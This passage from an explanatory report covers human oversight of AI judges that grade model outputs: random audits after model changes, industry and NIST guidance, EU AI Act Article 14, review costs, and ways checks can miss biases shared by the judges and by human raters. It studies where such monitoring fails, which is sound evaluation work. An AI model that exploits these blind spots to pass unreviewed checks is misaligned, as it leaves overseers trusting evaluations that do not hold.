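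A fixed set doesn't help when the evaluated model changes, since the set contains only the old model's outputs. People need to grade a random sample of the new model's outputs, again without seeing the judge's verdicts.

A team can only recheck in response to changes it knows about. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, and users' questions may gradually change. Dussert argues similarly that a system can pass a legal compliance assessment and later break the rules without any change to its code, because people have begun to use it differently. Regular audits catch some of these changes, so scheduling them is safer than waiting for an announcement.

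### Guidance and law

None of the main official and industry guidance sets a general rule for where people must review an AI judge's work. The nearest to a complete procedure is advice that Google issued in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

- Run the judge several times on the same output, since large swings in its scores suggest an ambiguous rubric.
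- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
- Use separate judges for separate criteria, and compare at least two different models on the same output.

Microsoft gives developers similar advice, with measures of agreement with people, consistency across runs and agreement between models.

Only the comparison with human verdicts requires people. The other checks take few resources and are worth running, but they can miss a bias. Google suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. This works if only one model changes, but not if both overrate the same new kind of answer.

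*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced an initial public draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It invited comments on the draft, numbered AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what a system does and what it is for. Using an AI judge to rank chatbots doesn't by itself bring a laboratory under Article 14, but a company that uses a model to screen job applicants is much more likely to be covered. The experiments on automation bias matter here because a recruiter who approves whatever shortlist the model suggests provides little real oversight.

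The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Dussert reported in May 2026 that an amending law would postpone them to 2 December 2027 but had not yet been formally adopted. Draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were open for consultation until 23 June, so the article's scope was not fully settled either.

### What human review costs

The most obvious drawback of human review is the expert time it takes. The Singapore team spent 200 hours labelling, or roughly six and a half minutes for each piece of feedback on a student's program. At that pace, 300 random audits would take one expert 33 hours, and having two people grade every output would double the total expert time.

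Reviewing false alarms can take far more time than audits. At the same pace, MagicSchool's 4,002 flags would have taken 437 hours to review, and its later 88 would take about ten. A team that cuts its false alarms this much can save several times the hours that random audits require.

Reviewers also get tired, and those who see hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. This is plausible, but Rohlfs and colleagues counted false alarms without measuring how carefully the analysts read them. They also cite research showing that frequent product warnings can make people more vigilant. Random audits carry a similar risk, because if 1% of outputs have a fault, about 297 of every 300 that an auditor reads will have none. A team can measure reviewers' attention by planting known errors, as Dong and colleagues did in an AI judge's scores for teaching videos.

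Adding more reviewer hours doesn't remove human bias. A second rater can expose one person's unusual taste, but blind ratings and random audits can't reveal a preference that the raters and the AI judge share. Controlled tests are better for finding shared preferences, such as padding an answer and checking whether its score rises.

Two of MagicSchool's judges assess reading level and writing style, and Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test whether these judges put students who are learning English at a disadvantage. A reviewer whose standards for good writing match the judges' could approve every verdict without noticing such a disadvantage.
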